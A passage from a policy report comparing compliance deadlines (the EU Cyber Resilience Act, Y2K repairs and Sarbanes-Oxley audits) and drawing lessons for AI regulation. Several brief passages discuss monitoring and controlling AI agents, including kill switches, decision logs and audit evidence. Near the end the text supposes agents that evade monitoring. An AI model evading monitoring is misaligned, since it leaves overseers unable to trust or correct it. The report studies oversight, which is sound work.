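The standards for a second EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, followed the same order. The act sets security requirements for products with digital elements, from smart locks to operating systems. Its first standard, published on 18 November 2026, also covers general principles and processes, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. But the planners had chosen that order in advance. *CEN-CLC JTC 13 / WG 9 Update* (Kokx, 2025) lists process standards as due in August 2026 and general product standards in October 2027. More specific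 standards will build on the general one, which is a sufficient reason to write it first.

Two first standards are too few to show why committees work in this order. Whatever the reason, companies face the same incentive, because for now the only recognised proof under the high-risk rules covers how they manage their work.

### What one company found missing

*Preparing an AI-Augmented SIEM for the EU Cyber Resilience Act* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes what a team found when it checked its own product, SEUXDR, against the act. SEUXDR monitors customers' computers for attacks and uses a language model to choose a response. The act requires companies to report incidents from September 2026 and meet the main security requirements from December 2027.

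Starting in October 2025, six engineers decided what counted as the product, listed its components, and collected evidence from automatic scanners and existing records. They then linked each risk to a control, a policy and a legal objective, listed the gaps, and generated reports for management. They ended with 30 risks and 65 controls, and addressed 27 of the 42 objectives that their software lists for the act.

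Most of the gaps were in documentation. Typically the control existed, but nobody had approved the policy, indexed the evidence or written down how fast the team must respond. Koutidis and colleagues conclude that the compliance engineer should prioritize approving policies and collating evidence over new controls.

The engineers also rehearsed reporting an actively exploited vulnerability, using a made-up case, and finished well within the 24 hours allowed for an early warning. They found that only one person held the account on the reporting portal, nobody had prepared a message to customers, and nobody had written down who gives legal approval. They fixed all three problems within a week.

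The finding fits the displacement view, since teams facing a deadline that mostly exposes missing documents will mostly write documents. But the study covers one product from a company that sells security, so the product probably had more controls in place than most. Koutidis and colleagues give no count of each type of gap, and there may be missing controls among the 15 remaining objectives. Three of the five authors work for Clone Systems, which makes both the product and the compliance software the team used, and no outside auditor checked the results. The software looks for gaps by checking whether each objective has a policy and evidence attached, so it is bound to be good at finding missing documents. The study doesn't measure how many hours the work took or what the six engineers would otherwise have done.

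The team rated the risk of unforeseen behaviour by the language model as critical. As evidence that it had addressed the risk, the team collected the model's decision logs, records of human approval, a test of the kill switch and a plan for undoing changes. From this evidence, an auditor could conclude that people are able to stop the model and reverse what it did, but could not tell how often it chooses a harmful response.

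### Whether the records are enough

Collecting evidence by hand is slow. In *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026) write that most teams produce compliance reports separately from the code that trains the model, so the evidence is six months old when an auditor asks for it. They added 16 properties to OSCAL, a format that the US standards agency NIST developed for security controls. These include the measure to calculate, the threshold it must meet and the justification for that threshold. Their software runs the checks during training and saves the results in the same format.

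One paper tests compliance software on a credit-scoring model with 1,000 records. The model passed four of five checks. It failed the check on age because the ratio between age groups was 0.286 and the policy required more than 0.50. A company could set the software to halt training when a check fails. The results table also gives the ratio between women and men as 0.818, just above the threshold of 0.80, but a breakdown elsewhere in the paper gives 0.787, which would have failed. The software can record a result instantly, but somebody still has to choose the right calculation. The lead author works for Venturalítica, the company behind the software.

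Automation like this could make compliance less work and free engineers for harder problems. But it works only for properties that someone can express as a formula and a threshold, so it also makes it even easier to provide evidence for controls where that was already easy.

Companies often have plenty of records of what their AI agents do, but those records may not contain the right information. Suppose the shop's log shows a change to the live site at 14:05, made from an employee's account. An investigator would also need to know whether the agent or the employee made the change, what the agent was allowed to do, and which rules applied at the time.

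*DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tests rules for judging whether records contain enough evidence, using 64 artificial cases. The cases cover eight types of record, such as audit trails and signed approvals, each in one complete version and seven damaged ones. Some damaged versions lack the approval, for example, and others have records that disagree about who acted. Only the eight complete cases contain enough evidence. A simple rule that accepted any case with a trace (a record of the agent's steps) wrongly accepted 48 of the 64, or 75%. A rule that looked for a ledger, such as a signed entry in an audit log, wrongly accepted 50%. Two stricter checks, one requiring four kinds of document together and the other testing whether each record was valid for its type, wrongly accepted none.

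The percentages are weak evidence about real companies. Each simple rule gave the same result for all eight types of record, so the 64 cases amount to eight different tests. The 75% comes from the trace rule accepting six of the seven kinds of damage Solozobov chose, and a different choice would have given a different figure. Solozobov, an independent researcher and the sole author, also deliberately made the simple rules weak.

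Solozobov's own scoring method never accepted an inadequate record, but it correctly judged which parts of the evidence were adequate only 56.25% of the time. It was right only 25% of the time about the evidence of what the agent had been allowed to do and what it actually did, which the shop would most need to know. An auditor using this method could therefore reject an incomplete record without being able to say exactly what was missing.

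### Practices that lose their purpose

*Decoupling* is when an organisation carries out a practice that doesn't serve its intended purpose. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguish this from the more familiar problem of a company that adopts a policy and ignores it. They argue that pressure to be accountable makes policies harder to ignore, so organisations increasingly follow them faithfully without knowing whether they achieve anything. Suppose the shop requires an engineer to review the agent's log every Friday. The engineer does so, but the log doesn't record which passwords the agent used. An inspector who checks whether the shop follows its policy will find that it does.

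This form of decoupling matters for displacement because it uses resources. A pointless weekly review takes an engineer away from other work, while a policy that everyone ignores takes almost no one's time. Bromley and Powell list this diversion of resources from an organisation's main goals among its consequences.

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that as auditing spread through British public life, auditors increasingly checked an organisation's own systems of control, because the work itself was too large or too specialised to check directly. Organisations responded by making themselves easier to audit. Similarly, an auditor who can't judge whether a frontier model is safe may instead check whether the developer followed its own procedure for deciding that it was. Power's book is an interpretation and doesn't measure how often audits lose their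 purpose.

Some researchers want to assess documents and behaviour together. Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, argues that technical teams score how agents behave while governance teams separately maintain checklists. The paper proposes an index that gives an agent four scores out of 100, for its behaviour, the instructions and tools it works with, its compliance evidence and the company's control over it. The total is the fourth root of their product. An agent with three scores of 90 and a behaviour score of 30 would get 68, compared with 75 for an ordinary average. A critical safety failure blocks release whatever the total. Bousetouane works for the company behind the index. A good score still depends on good tests of behaviour.

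A strong reply in favour of documentation is that companies often find faults because someone had to write something down. Nobody can test an agent that isn't on the inventory. The credit model's failure on age was found because someone had written a check for it, and the security team found its missing legal approval by rehearsing a report that the law would require. Koutidis and colleagues add that engineers can use the links they made for compliance to trace a newly announced vulnerability to the affected component in a few clicks.

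The reply is more convincing for some documents than others. A written check can reveal only the faults somebody thought to look for, and a signed password policy reveals none. But if the shop logs every password its agent uses, an engineer reading the log might discover a problem nobody had predicted.

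## A date that could not move: Year 2000 computer repairs

The Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, gave computer owners in the late 1990s a deadline that paperwork could not meet, because programs that mishandled dates would go wrong on 1 January 2000. An inspector, by contrast, can accept a written policy whether or not it prevents anything. Y2K therefore shows what a deadline can do when it applies to the result.

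### Two missing digits

In the 1950s and 1960s, computer memory was so expensive that programmers stored only the last two digits of the year. They expected the problem to disappear as owners updated their machines, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. Many owners kept the old software. Suppose a pension program calculates the age of a woman born in 1930 by subtracting 30 from the two-digit year. It gets 69 in 1999, but in 2000 it subtracts 30 from 00, gets −30, and may refuse to pay her.

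Correcting one such sum was easy, but an organisation had to find them all. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress, wrote a guide to the work, *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997). The guide describes the problem as massive and complex but not technically challenging. Many federal systems were 20 to 25 years old and poorly documented, and some had millions of lines of code.

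No government could postpone the year 2000 the way the EU could postpone its high-risk rules when the standards were late. The test of a repair was also objective, since a system either handled the new dates or didn't. Engineers could run the test early by setting the clock forward on a test machine. An agency whose repairs failed would be affected itself, for example by being unable to send payments.

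### Five phases and an earlier target

GAO's guide divides the work into five phases. In the first, *awareness*, managers learn about the problem, appoint someone to run the programme and win the support of senior executives. In *assessment*, the agency lists all its systems and ranks them by how much harm their failure would do. It must fix the *mission-critical* ones, which its core work depends on, and can leave marginal ones until later.

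*Renovation* means converting, replacing or retiring each system, and building "bridges" that translate dates between systems that store them differently. In *validation*, engineers test one program alone, then linked programs, then the whole system, and finally the system with live data. GAO expected validation to take over a year and more than half of the budget. *Implementation* puts the repaired systems back into daily use, sometimes alongside the old versions. Formal testing generally finds 80–90% of software errors, according to the guide, so agencies needed time to find the rest once the systems were in use.

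For that reason the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) moved its target for having repaired systems in use from November 1999 to March 1999. It made the change in its report on the situation in late 1997, so that agencies could run the systems under normal conditions for some months.

The table shows how many mission-critical systems the 24 largest agencies listed and what share they reported as ready. The figures come from OMB reports, including *Progress on Year 2000 Conversion* (1998 and 1999) and a White House copy of the August 1998 report. Some numbers in the last column are estimates, calculated by multiplying the other two figures in the same row.

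| Date | Systems on the list | Share ready | Number ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1997 | 8,562 | 19% | about 1,630 |
| November 1997 | 8,589 | 27% | 2,296 |
| February 1998 | 7,850 | 35% | about 2,750 |
| May 1998 | 7,336 | 40% | about 2,930 |
| August 1998 | 7,343 | 50% | about 3,670 |
| December 1999 | 6,175 | 99.9% | 6,167 |

GAO director Willemssen (1999) told Congress in *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* that the share of mission-critical federal systems ready for 2000 rose from 61% in November 1998 to 79% in February 1999 and 92% by the end of March. Eleven agencies missed the March target but still had nine months before January 1, 2000. By mid-December, only eight systems were not ready, most of them administrative.

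Agencies reported these figures themselves, and some were wrong. At the end of 1998 the health department listed 54 Medicare systems run by outside contractors as ready. Willemssen reported that an independent checker had found serious problems and that none of the 54 was ready. Independent checking was worth its considerable cost because it found false claims of readiness while agencies still had a year to act.

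Agencies also wrote contingency plans, which described how to keep working if a system failed, for example by processing forms by hand. They submitted the first plans in June 1999. In October they submitted updated versions, along with "day one" plans that set out who would be on duty over the New Year weekend and what they would check first.

### A shorter list

OMB let each agency decide which of its systems were mission-critical, and the March target covered only those. An agency could therefore raise its percentage of ready systems by repairing a system or by taking an unrepaired one off the list. Between November 1997 and May 1998, the number of ready systems rose by about 640, while the list shrank by 1,253. If the list had stayed the same length, about 34% of systems would have been ready in May, instead of 40%.

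The Defense Department's list fell from 3,695 systems to 2,915 in about six months because the department had reclassified 780 systems rather than repairing them, Government Executive (1998) reported. In a later quarter, the number of Defense systems needing repair fell by 483, but the number ready rose by only 92, according to the figures in Route Fifty's *Defense's forecast of 2000 repairs spending is increasing, report says* (1999).

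The housing department is an even clearer case. *No. of Y2K 'Critical' Systems Drops* (Allbritton, 1999) reports that the department's list shrank from 231 systems to 62, while the share that were ready rose from 22% to 73%. Those percentages imply about 51 ready systems before and about 45 after, so the whole improvement came from the shorter list. Allbritton also calculated from GAO figures that 55.6% of the government's systems would have been ready in early 1999, instead of 79%, if agencies had not dropped or redefined 3,323 systems. That calculation counts all the dropped systems as unready, including any that agencies had retired or merged, so it exaggerates the effect.

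Agencies also had innocent reasons for shortening the lists. GAO wanted them to rank their systems, and many of the first lists were poor. In the Defense Department, six components had labelled all their systems mission-critical and three had labelled fewer than 10%. The agriculture department's list fell from 1,239 systems to 353, but its Y2K director told Allbritton that most of the original entries were separate programs that the department had since consolidated.

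The staff director of the House subcommittee that graded agencies on their progress said it had reviewed the question with GAO and found no evidence of gaming. Another subcommittee staff member still suspected some. Robert Alloway, who had worked for Congress on Y2K, thought agencies were right to drop about 500 of the systems but had dropped many others to avoid attention.

The relabelling may have done little harm. By December 1999 agencies reported that they had also finished work on more than 97% of the systems not listed as critical, which would include those they had taken off the critical list and kept in use. The deadline was the same for every system, so relabelling could delay a repair but gave no lasting reason to skip it. Delay still mattered when time was short. In 1998 GAO found that the Defense Department was spending limited resources on less important systems while most of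 its critical ones remained unrepaired.

### What failed

*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, found that organisations had reported hundreds of problems, that they had fixed most of them quickly, and that none had caused serious disruption. In Delaware, 800 slot machines shut down because they read the date as 1 January 1900. Seven nuclear power plants had minor faults in systems unrelated to safety.

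A few failures were more worrying. A ground station that processed data from US intelligence satellites failed shortly after midnight Greenwich time and didn't fully recover until 3 January, according to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000). A system that warns airports of dangerous wind changes stopped at eight sites for about two hours, which could have affected flights in severe weather. Some faults came from the repairs. In Milwaukee, a phone company's Y2K update filled the government listings in the directory with errors, and the company had to reprint them.

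The full number of failures is unknown, because companies had no reason to publicise their problems. Willemssen (2000) explained in *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* that the government's reporting system mainly collected incidents that reduced service. Minor faults could therefore go unreported. Abroad, 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many there.

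### What agencies postponed, and what they kept

Y2K work took money and staff from other projects, as the displacement view predicts. The agriculture department's chief information officer had to approve any computer purchase above $25,000, and could do so only for emergencies and Y2K repairs. The US Agency for International Development delayed its modernisation programme and planned to move at least $16.9 million to repairs, mostly from that programme. OMB also made other technology funding for 1999 depend on Y2K progress. Haste also created risks, and GAO criticised the aviation agency for giving foreign nationals access to highly sensitive air traffic systems to repair and review the software.

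But the deadline also brought new money and people. In October 1998 Congress provided $3.35 billion in emergency funds, and the government let agencies rehire retired staff without the usual cut in their salary or military pension. The Treasury said it could not have made some of its critical systems ready without the emergency money and the freedom to move its own funds. In the multitask model, extra capacity like this offsets some of the displacement.

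Some of the spending also replaced old equipment sooner. The Commerce Department pointed out that part of it may have gone to investments that organisations would eventually have made anyway. The Postal Service completely renovated its information systems.

Agencies also learned what computers they had. The chair of the President's Y2K council said no federal agency had a complete inventory of its technology before the repairs. The Environmental Protection Agency gained a full list of its hardware, software and licences, and the housing department reused its map of connected systems for several later projects. Many organisations documented their old software for the first time. These inventories were easy to show to outsiders, and engineers needed them for the repairs, so in this case producing evidence and doing the hard work supported each other. However, GAO took many of its reports of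 these benefits from the agencies' own accounts and did not verify those accounts.

The inventories outlasted the money. In January 2000 the State Department's chief information officer testified that a lack of funding was a key obstacle to protecting critical computer systems from attack. Protecting these systems was the closest thing to a next project for the same staff and tools, but it had no deadline like 1 January 2000. The Senate committee also worried that organisations would quickly disband their Y2K teams and lose the expertise.

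### Whether the spending was necessary

Federal agencies estimated they would spend a total of $8.38 billion on Y2K. The Commerce Department put the cost to US government and business at about $100 billion, and the research firm Gartner put it at $150–225 billion. Global estimates ranged from $320 billion to $500 billion. These totals are rough because organisations had no agreed way to count the cost.

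The economist John Quiggin (2005) pointed out that countries that had spent little on repairs also had few failures, which suggests that much of the spending elsewhere was unnecessary. The Senate committee's report partly supports this view. It names Italy, Spain and Russia as countries that most analysts thought had spent less per person than the US, and describes the low level of disruption abroad as somewhat surprising. Some forecasts were also far too high. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts expected 2–3% of the chips built into other equipment to fail, but tests in the last months of 1999 put the rate at 0.001%.

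The committee offered several replies. Countries that spent less also depended less on computers, and late starters could use American tools and learn from earlier repairs. They had done more work in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders realised, and multinational companies had repaired their own systems abroad. Some organisations switched to manual operation, and others set their clocks back, which only postponed the fault. Senator Bob Bennett, who chaired the committee, said there had been more problems overseas than the press reported, according to the Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*.

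These replies weaken the comparison between countries, but some also support Quiggin. If late starters could repair their systems faster with borrowed tools, and working by hand was often good enough, many organisations could have spent less. The committee had also spent nearly two years urging people to prepare, so it was hardly a neutral judge of whether the preparation was worthwhile.

Better evidence comes from organisations that didn't make the repairs. By mid-February 2000, Medicare's contractors had received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099 from 872 submitters, and officials traced most of them to providers that hadn't upgraded their systems. The contractors returned the claims, which was a nuisance but probably not a disaster. For a doctor's billing program, it may have been cheaper to wait and fix the software after it failed. Waiting would have been reckless for air traffic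 control. The evidence supports repairing the critical systems, but it doesn't show that all the spending was necessary.

### What carries over to AI

Y2K shows that organisations can finish an enormous, tedious job by a fixed date, but the job was hard mainly because of its size. Engineers knew what a correct repair looked like before they started. Nobody knows what a correct repair for agent misbehaviour looks like, so a fixed deadline wouldn't by itself produce one.

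Y2K repairs were also easier to test. The checkers who rejected the 54 Medicare systems could compare each result with the right date. The shop's engineers can test their agent in simulated repair jobs, but they can't observe in advance what it will do on next month's real ones. A few AI duties, such as the EU's ban on sexual images made without consent, can be tested much as Y2K repairs were. Lawmakers could write more duties that require a measurable result by a set date. Most current duties are more like the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 US law that made companies document their financial controls.

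Most AI compliance deadlines resemble the March 1999 target more than the new year itself. Agencies chose which systems counted and reported their own progress, much as a frontier developer writes the framework that a regulator will hold it to. But every system was tested when the new year arrived, including those that agencies had taken off their lists. A developer that promises too little in its framework may never face a test like that unless there is an accident.

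## Duties to prove internal control: the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting frauds at large companies such as Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 of the act made listed companies report every year on whether they had adequate safeguards against errors and fraud in their accounts. Companies could meet this duty largely by producing documents. Researchers have had two decades to study the results.

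### What Section 404 requires

An *internal control over financial reporting* is a measure that helps keep a company's accounts accurate. For example, a furniture maker might not let the clerk who adds suppliers to the payment system also pay them, because someone who can do both could invent a supplier and send it money.

Section 404 requires managers to assess their company's controls and publish the result in the annual report. The outside auditor who checks the accounts must also test the controls and give an opinion on them, called an *attestation*. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Debt-Equity Choice When Securities Regulations are Scaled by Equity Values* (2016) summarises the work as a duty to "formally document, test, and report publicly".

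The act made companies disclose weak controls but didn't require them to have better ones. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014), a review of more than 120 studies, points out that a 1977 law already required controls good enough to give reasonable assurance that companies' records were accurate. After 2002 a company could still lawfully keep weak controls if it disclosed them. Congress relied on investors, lenders and the threat of lawsuits to make companies fix what they disclosed.

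The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, set different deadlines for companies depending on their *public float*, the market value of the shares that outsiders hold. The table shows how the deadlines moved, according to *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2008). Each deadline applied to financial years ending on or after the date shown.

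| SEC decision | Float of $75 million or more | Float below $75 million |
|---|---|---|
| First proposal | 15 Sep 2003 | 15 Sep 2003 |
| 27 May 2003 | 15 Jun 2004 | 15 Apr 2005 |
| 24 Feb 2004 | 15 Nov 2004 | 15 Jul 2005 |
| 2 Mar 2005 | No change | 15 Jul 2006 |
| 21 Sep 2005 | No change | 15 Jul 2007 |
| 9 Aug 2006 (proposal) | No change | 15 Dec 2007 for the managers' part, a year later for the audit |

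Small companies began assessing their own controls in 2007. The SEC kept postponing the audit of those controls, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted small companies from it. In 2020 the SEC extended the exemption to most companies with less than $100 million in annual revenue (McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues, *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers*, 2019, revised 2024).

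Many more companies may soon be exempt from the audit of internal control. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Reforms to Simplify Reporting and Ease Public Offering Framework* describes a 2026 proposal to apply the fullest duties only to companies with a float above $2 billion, up from $700 million, and to abolish the category just below. About 81% of the US companies that the SEC analysed could then be exempt, the law professor Georgiev (2026) wrote in a letter opposing the proposal in its current form. Ouseph (2026), in *SEC Reporting Changes Are Coming. Is Your Infrastructure Ready?*, reports that some finance teams are waiting for the final rules instead of acting.

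### The first year

The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that sets standards for auditors and inspects their work. The PCAOB issued its first standard for control audits, Auditing Standard No. 2, in March 2004, eight months before the larger companies' deadline. The SEC had not written detailed guidance for managers, so they used the auditors' standard instead.

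At the furniture maker, staff would start by listing the important accounts and the processes behind them, such as sales, payroll and purchasing. For each process they would write down what could go wrong and which control should prevent it. They would then test the controls, perhaps by checking a sample of 30 payments for second signatures. If they found a *material weakness*, a gap serious enough that a large error could reach the published accounts, managers would have to disclose it. The auditors would run their own tests, including "walk-throughs" in which they followed a transaction from the first order to the final accounts.

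Much of this effort went into controls that could hardly have affected the accounts as a whole. Compliance Week blamed the standard's many prescriptive requirements for overzealous auditing, and mentioned auditors' fear of being sued. An auditor who skipped a control that later failed might have to defend the decision in court, while testing an unimportant one mostly cost the client money. Managers had a similar reason to document anything the auditor might ask about. Treasury & Risk's *SEC Approves PCAOB Auditing Standard 5* (2007) called the result a "documentation free-for-all".

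Complying with Section 404 was expensive. By one estimate in Coates and Srinivasan's review, the largest thousand US companies spent an average of $5.9 million each on it in the first year. Small companies paid far more relative to their size. According to RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?*, the median audit fee in 2004 among companies worth up to $75 million was 1.14% of revenue for those that filed control reports and 0.79% for those that didn't. For companies worth more than $1 billion, the shares were 0.13% and 0.07%.

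These figures probably overstate the lasting cost. Some companies were catching up on controls they should have had since 1977, and some of the spending was a reusable investment. By the second year, the total cost was 15–40% lower, according to surveys. The first round of audits also found many problems. In 2005, auditors gave a negative opinion on the controls of 16.9% of the companies they had to assess.

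### Starting from the largest risks

On 25 July 2007 the SEC approved a replacement, Auditing Standard No. 5, according to the PCAOB (2007). Auditors had to use it for financial years ending on or after 15 November 2007. The SEC also issued guidance for managers, who had lacked it in the first years.

Under the new "top-down" standard, auditors begin with controls that affect the whole company, such as the board's oversight of its accounts, and work down to individual processes where a serious error is plausible. Hamilton (2007), on a blog about securities regulation, notes that the PCAOB wanted auditors to concentrate on the closing of the accounts at the end of a period and on controls against fraud by managers. For low-risk areas, auditors can test less, draw on what they learned in earlier years and use the internal auditors' work. At the furniture maker, they would look closely at whether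 the finance chief can alter the year-end figures unnoticed, and spend much less time on the office stationery budget.

Most respondents to a large SEC survey said that the changes had cut their costs by 25% or more a year. A study by Doogar, Sivadasan and Solomon, which Coates and Srinivasan also cite, is better evidence that auditors both reduced and redirected their effort. Audit fees fell on average and matched each client's fraud risk more closely than before.

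The saving didn't last everywhere. McCallen and colleagues, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, compared companies with a float between $25 million and $125 million from 2004 to 2015 and found no immediate drop in the extra cost of the audit after 2007. The cost fell in 2009 and 2010 but returned to about its early level from 2011, after regulators began to worry that companies and auditors were paying too little attention to controls. Some of the savings may have come from careless testing instead of better targeting. Either way, inspections seem to have influenced auditors at least as much as the wording of the standard did.

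An AI deadline could lead to a similar sequence of events. Congress required evidence from all listed companies before anyone had decided which controls deserved the most attention, so companies and auditors facing a deadline produced evidence about nearly everything. After three years of complaints and experience, regulators told auditors to start with the areas where serious errors were most likely. This didn't require a new law because Congress had let the PCAOB revise its own standards with the SEC's approval.

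Auditors also had long experience of how accounts go wrong, including the common ways managers inflate profits. Developers have much less experience of how AI agents misbehave. If a regulator told them to concentrate on the largest risks, they might disagree about which risks those are, or choose the ones they already know how to test.

### Companies just above and below the line

Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, used the $75 million line as a natural experiment, comparing companies that had to comply with similar companies that didn't. A company with a float of $76 million is much like one with $74 million, so a large difference between the two groups after 2004 is probably due to the duty to comply.

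Filing a control report raised audit fees by 86%, or roughly $528,000 for the average company in the comparison, which had a market value of about $135 million. The companies that filed also reported lower accruals, the profit they had recorded but not yet received in cash. Managers can inflate profits by being optimistic about accruals, so Iliev took this as a sign of more cautious accounting. On balance, though, the duty reduced the market value of small companies. Share prices of companies below the size cutoff rose when the SEC postponed their deadline.

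The results cover only small companies and mostly the first year, which was the most expensive. The comparison is also less reliable because some companies appear to have moved across the threshold. Iliev noticed this, and Gao and colleagues studied it in detail.

They compared companies below the line with companies that were already above it, before and after the SEC's first postponement. The second group had little reason to shrink, because a company that crossed the line could originally escape only if its float and revenue both fell below $25 million for two years running. The sample had 6,946 yearly observations of companies worth up to $150 million. In the 2008 draft, companies below the line became 8.5 percentage points more likely to be below it a year later, relative to the comparison group. (On average, 77% of the sample stayed below.)

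Exempt companies closest to the threshold, with a float of $45 million or more, cut their yearly investment by 3.3% of total assets compared with smaller exempt companies and were more likely to pay cash out to shareholders. Some companies also seem to have tried to lower their share price temporarily. The SEC measured float on the last business day of the second financial quarter, and in that quarter the share of bad news in exempt companies' announcements was 28.9 percentage points higher than the comparison implied. That figure comes from only 175 observations, but *A study of firms surrounding the threshold of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Compliance* also found companies temporarily reducing their market value in the second quarter.

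Managers may have avoided the audit because it was bad value for shareholders, or because they didn't want an auditor examining their own conduct. Gao and colleagues didn't try to separate the two explanations. Either way, a fixed threshold can lead a company to change its size instead of its controls. AI laws have thresholds too, such as the $500 million in revenue that makes a frontier developer "large". The effect is probably smaller for these laws, because few companies are likely to be near that threshold and an AI company would give up a great deal by shrinking.

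Investors' views of the audit may also have changed over time. *To exempt or not to exempt non-accelerated filers* reports that small companies' share prices fell on 4 November 2009, when the SEC announced that it would exempt them from the audit permanently. Most of the fall was among companies that hadn't had the audit voluntarily. By then auditors had several years' experience and were following a less demanding standard, so investors may have thought the audit was worth more, or cost less, than in 2004.

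### What auditors had less time for

Section 404 also gives some direct evidence of displacement, because auditors were in short supply. The SEC shortened the deadlines for larger companies' accounts around the time it introduced the control audits. *Unexpected Consequences* found that the strain led auditors to allocate staff in ways that hurt small clients, even though those clients were exempt from both rules.

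Control audits may also have taken auditors' attention from the accounts. *Integration of Internal Control and Financial Statement Audits* (Bhaskar, Schroeder and Shepardson, 2019) compared small companies whose auditors had to examine both controls and accounts with companies whose auditors examined only the accounts, from 2007 to 2013. Companies with the combined audit were more likely to publish accounts with material errors. The multitask model predicts this when g is positive, if the same people do both jobs in the same busy weeks. But the two groups also differed in size, so differences other than the type of audit might explain some of the result.

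Managers also seem to have switched methods. Before 2002 they increasingly met profit targets by adjusting accruals, which an auditor can question. Afterwards they did less of this and more *real earnings management*, which means changing the business itself to improve the reported figures. For example, the furniture maker might cancel its spring advertising to reach a profit target. The accounts would be accurate and an auditor would have no grounds to object, even if the company lost customers. Coates and Srinivasan say this shift offset part of the improvement.

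Other fears about displacement have less support. Some researchers found that US companies cut investment and research after 2002 compared with companies in Britain and Canada. But Albuquerque and Zhu compared companies on either side of the $75 million line and found similar declines in both groups, starting in 1999 or earlier, so Section 404 is an unlikely cause of the general decline. In interviews, company directors worried that a focus on compliance drew attention away from managing risk, but they also said the act had strengthened audit committees.

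### Better accounts and earlier detection

Some evidence suggests that the act helped auditors detect fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that auditors were the first to detect 24% of frauds at public companies after the act, up from 6% before. An auditor who has to learn how a company approves payments is presumably more likely to notice an unusual one.

The new reporting on controls also appears to have led companies to announce more corrections to their old accounts, according to a study for the US Treasury by Susan Scholz, an accounting professor (described in Hamilton, 2008). The increase seems to have come largely from people finding existing errors rather than from worse accounting. The number of corrections later fell sharply, and the errors corrected tended to be smaller and were more often honest mistakes.

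The disclosures also gave companies a reason to fix real problems. In one study, a company's cost of raising money from shareholders rose by 0.93 percentage points around its first disclosure of a control problem, and fell by 1.51 points for companies that fixed theirs. In the multitask model, this raises a2, the reward for work that the legal duty doesn't measure directly. Between 2004 and 2006, 733 US companies disclosed a material weakness, and 59% of them had fixed it a year later. Those that fixed it often hired better-qualified finance chiefs, so their spending went toward skills as well as documents, and their reported profits became more reliable.

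The PCAOB's inspections also improved the quality of the auditors available to public companies. DeFond and Lennox found that 607 of 1,233 small audit firms stopped auditing public companies after the act. The firms that left were, on average, lower in quality than those that stayed, and their former clients got better audits from the firms that replaced them.

Managers also became somewhat more positive. In the SEC's survey of 2008 and 2009, 19% of respondents saw a net benefit from Section 404 for the last completed year, and another 20% thought costs and benefits were equal. For the year in progress, 26% saw a net benefit. In a 2013 GAO survey, 80% of the companies that responded said the auditor's attestation had improved the quality of their controls, but only about a quarter of the companies GAO contacted replied.

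Most of these findings are hard to interpret because the act applied to every large listed company at once. Without a similar group that escaped it, researchers can't easily separate its effects from those of new stock exchange rules, tougher enforcement and the shock of the scandals. Studies that use the staggered compliance dates give better evidence. European companies listed in the US had to comply later than American ones, and the accuracy of analysts' forecasts of their profits then improved more than it did for similar companies without a US listing. However, McCallen and colleagues found no improvement from the audit in the reliability of small companies' accounts between 2004 and 2015. Coates and Srinivasan conclude that the quality of financial reporting probably rose after the act, but that research can't yet show how much of the rise the act caused, or whether its benefits exceeded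 its costs.

### Clean reports from companies with weak controls

The share of companies that received a negative opinion on their controls fell from 16.9% in 2005 to 2.4% in 2010. Either controls improved greatly, or companies and auditors became less likely to report bad ones.

Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, tested whether companies disclose weak controls by studying those that later had to correct accounting errors caused by such weaknesses. Only 32.4% had admitted a weakness in the control reports they filed with the faulty accounts. The rest had told investors that their controls were effective, and the share that admitted a weakness fell over the period.

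Incentives seem to partly explain why some companies didn't report weaknesses in their controls. Rice and Weber found that companies were less likely to report a weakness if they needed to raise money or paid their auditor large fees for other services. They were more likely to report one if the auditor had put in more work, or if the managers or the auditor had recently changed, since new people have less reason to defend what their predecessors signed.

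Companies that disclosed weaknesses could even fare worse than those that didn't. Rice, Weber and Wu later examined 659 companies that corrected their accounts between late 2004 and 2010, of which 134 had reported material weaknesses beforehand and 525 had not, according to the American Accounting Association. The 525 that had not were less likely to face lawsuits, SEC sanctions or the departure of managers and auditors. Unlike managers who had disclosed a weakness, their managers could plausibly say they hadn't known about the problem.

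The 32.4% figure comes from a sample containing only companies whose accounts turned out to be wrong. A company that found a weakness in time, fixed it and published correct accounts wouldn't appear in the sample, which therefore leaves out many of the cases in which Section 404 worked. For that reason, the figure doesn't mean that control reports miss two-thirds of all weaknesses. It does show that a report of effective controls, even with an auditor's agreement, is weak evidence that the controls are good.

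A frontier developer's reports on its own models may have the same problem. A developer that records that its agents sometimes evade monitoring may find it harder to plead ignorance after an accident, so its lawyers may prefer that it not investigate closely. A state that receives few incident reports can't tell whether the models behave well or the developers aren't looking. Rice and Weber could check the control reports because companies later corrected their accounts, which revealed weaknesses the reports had left out. Nobody routinely corrects the record of what an AI agent did, so a regulator would need another check, such as independent tests or access to the developer's logs.

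## Duties that outsiders can see: the GDPR

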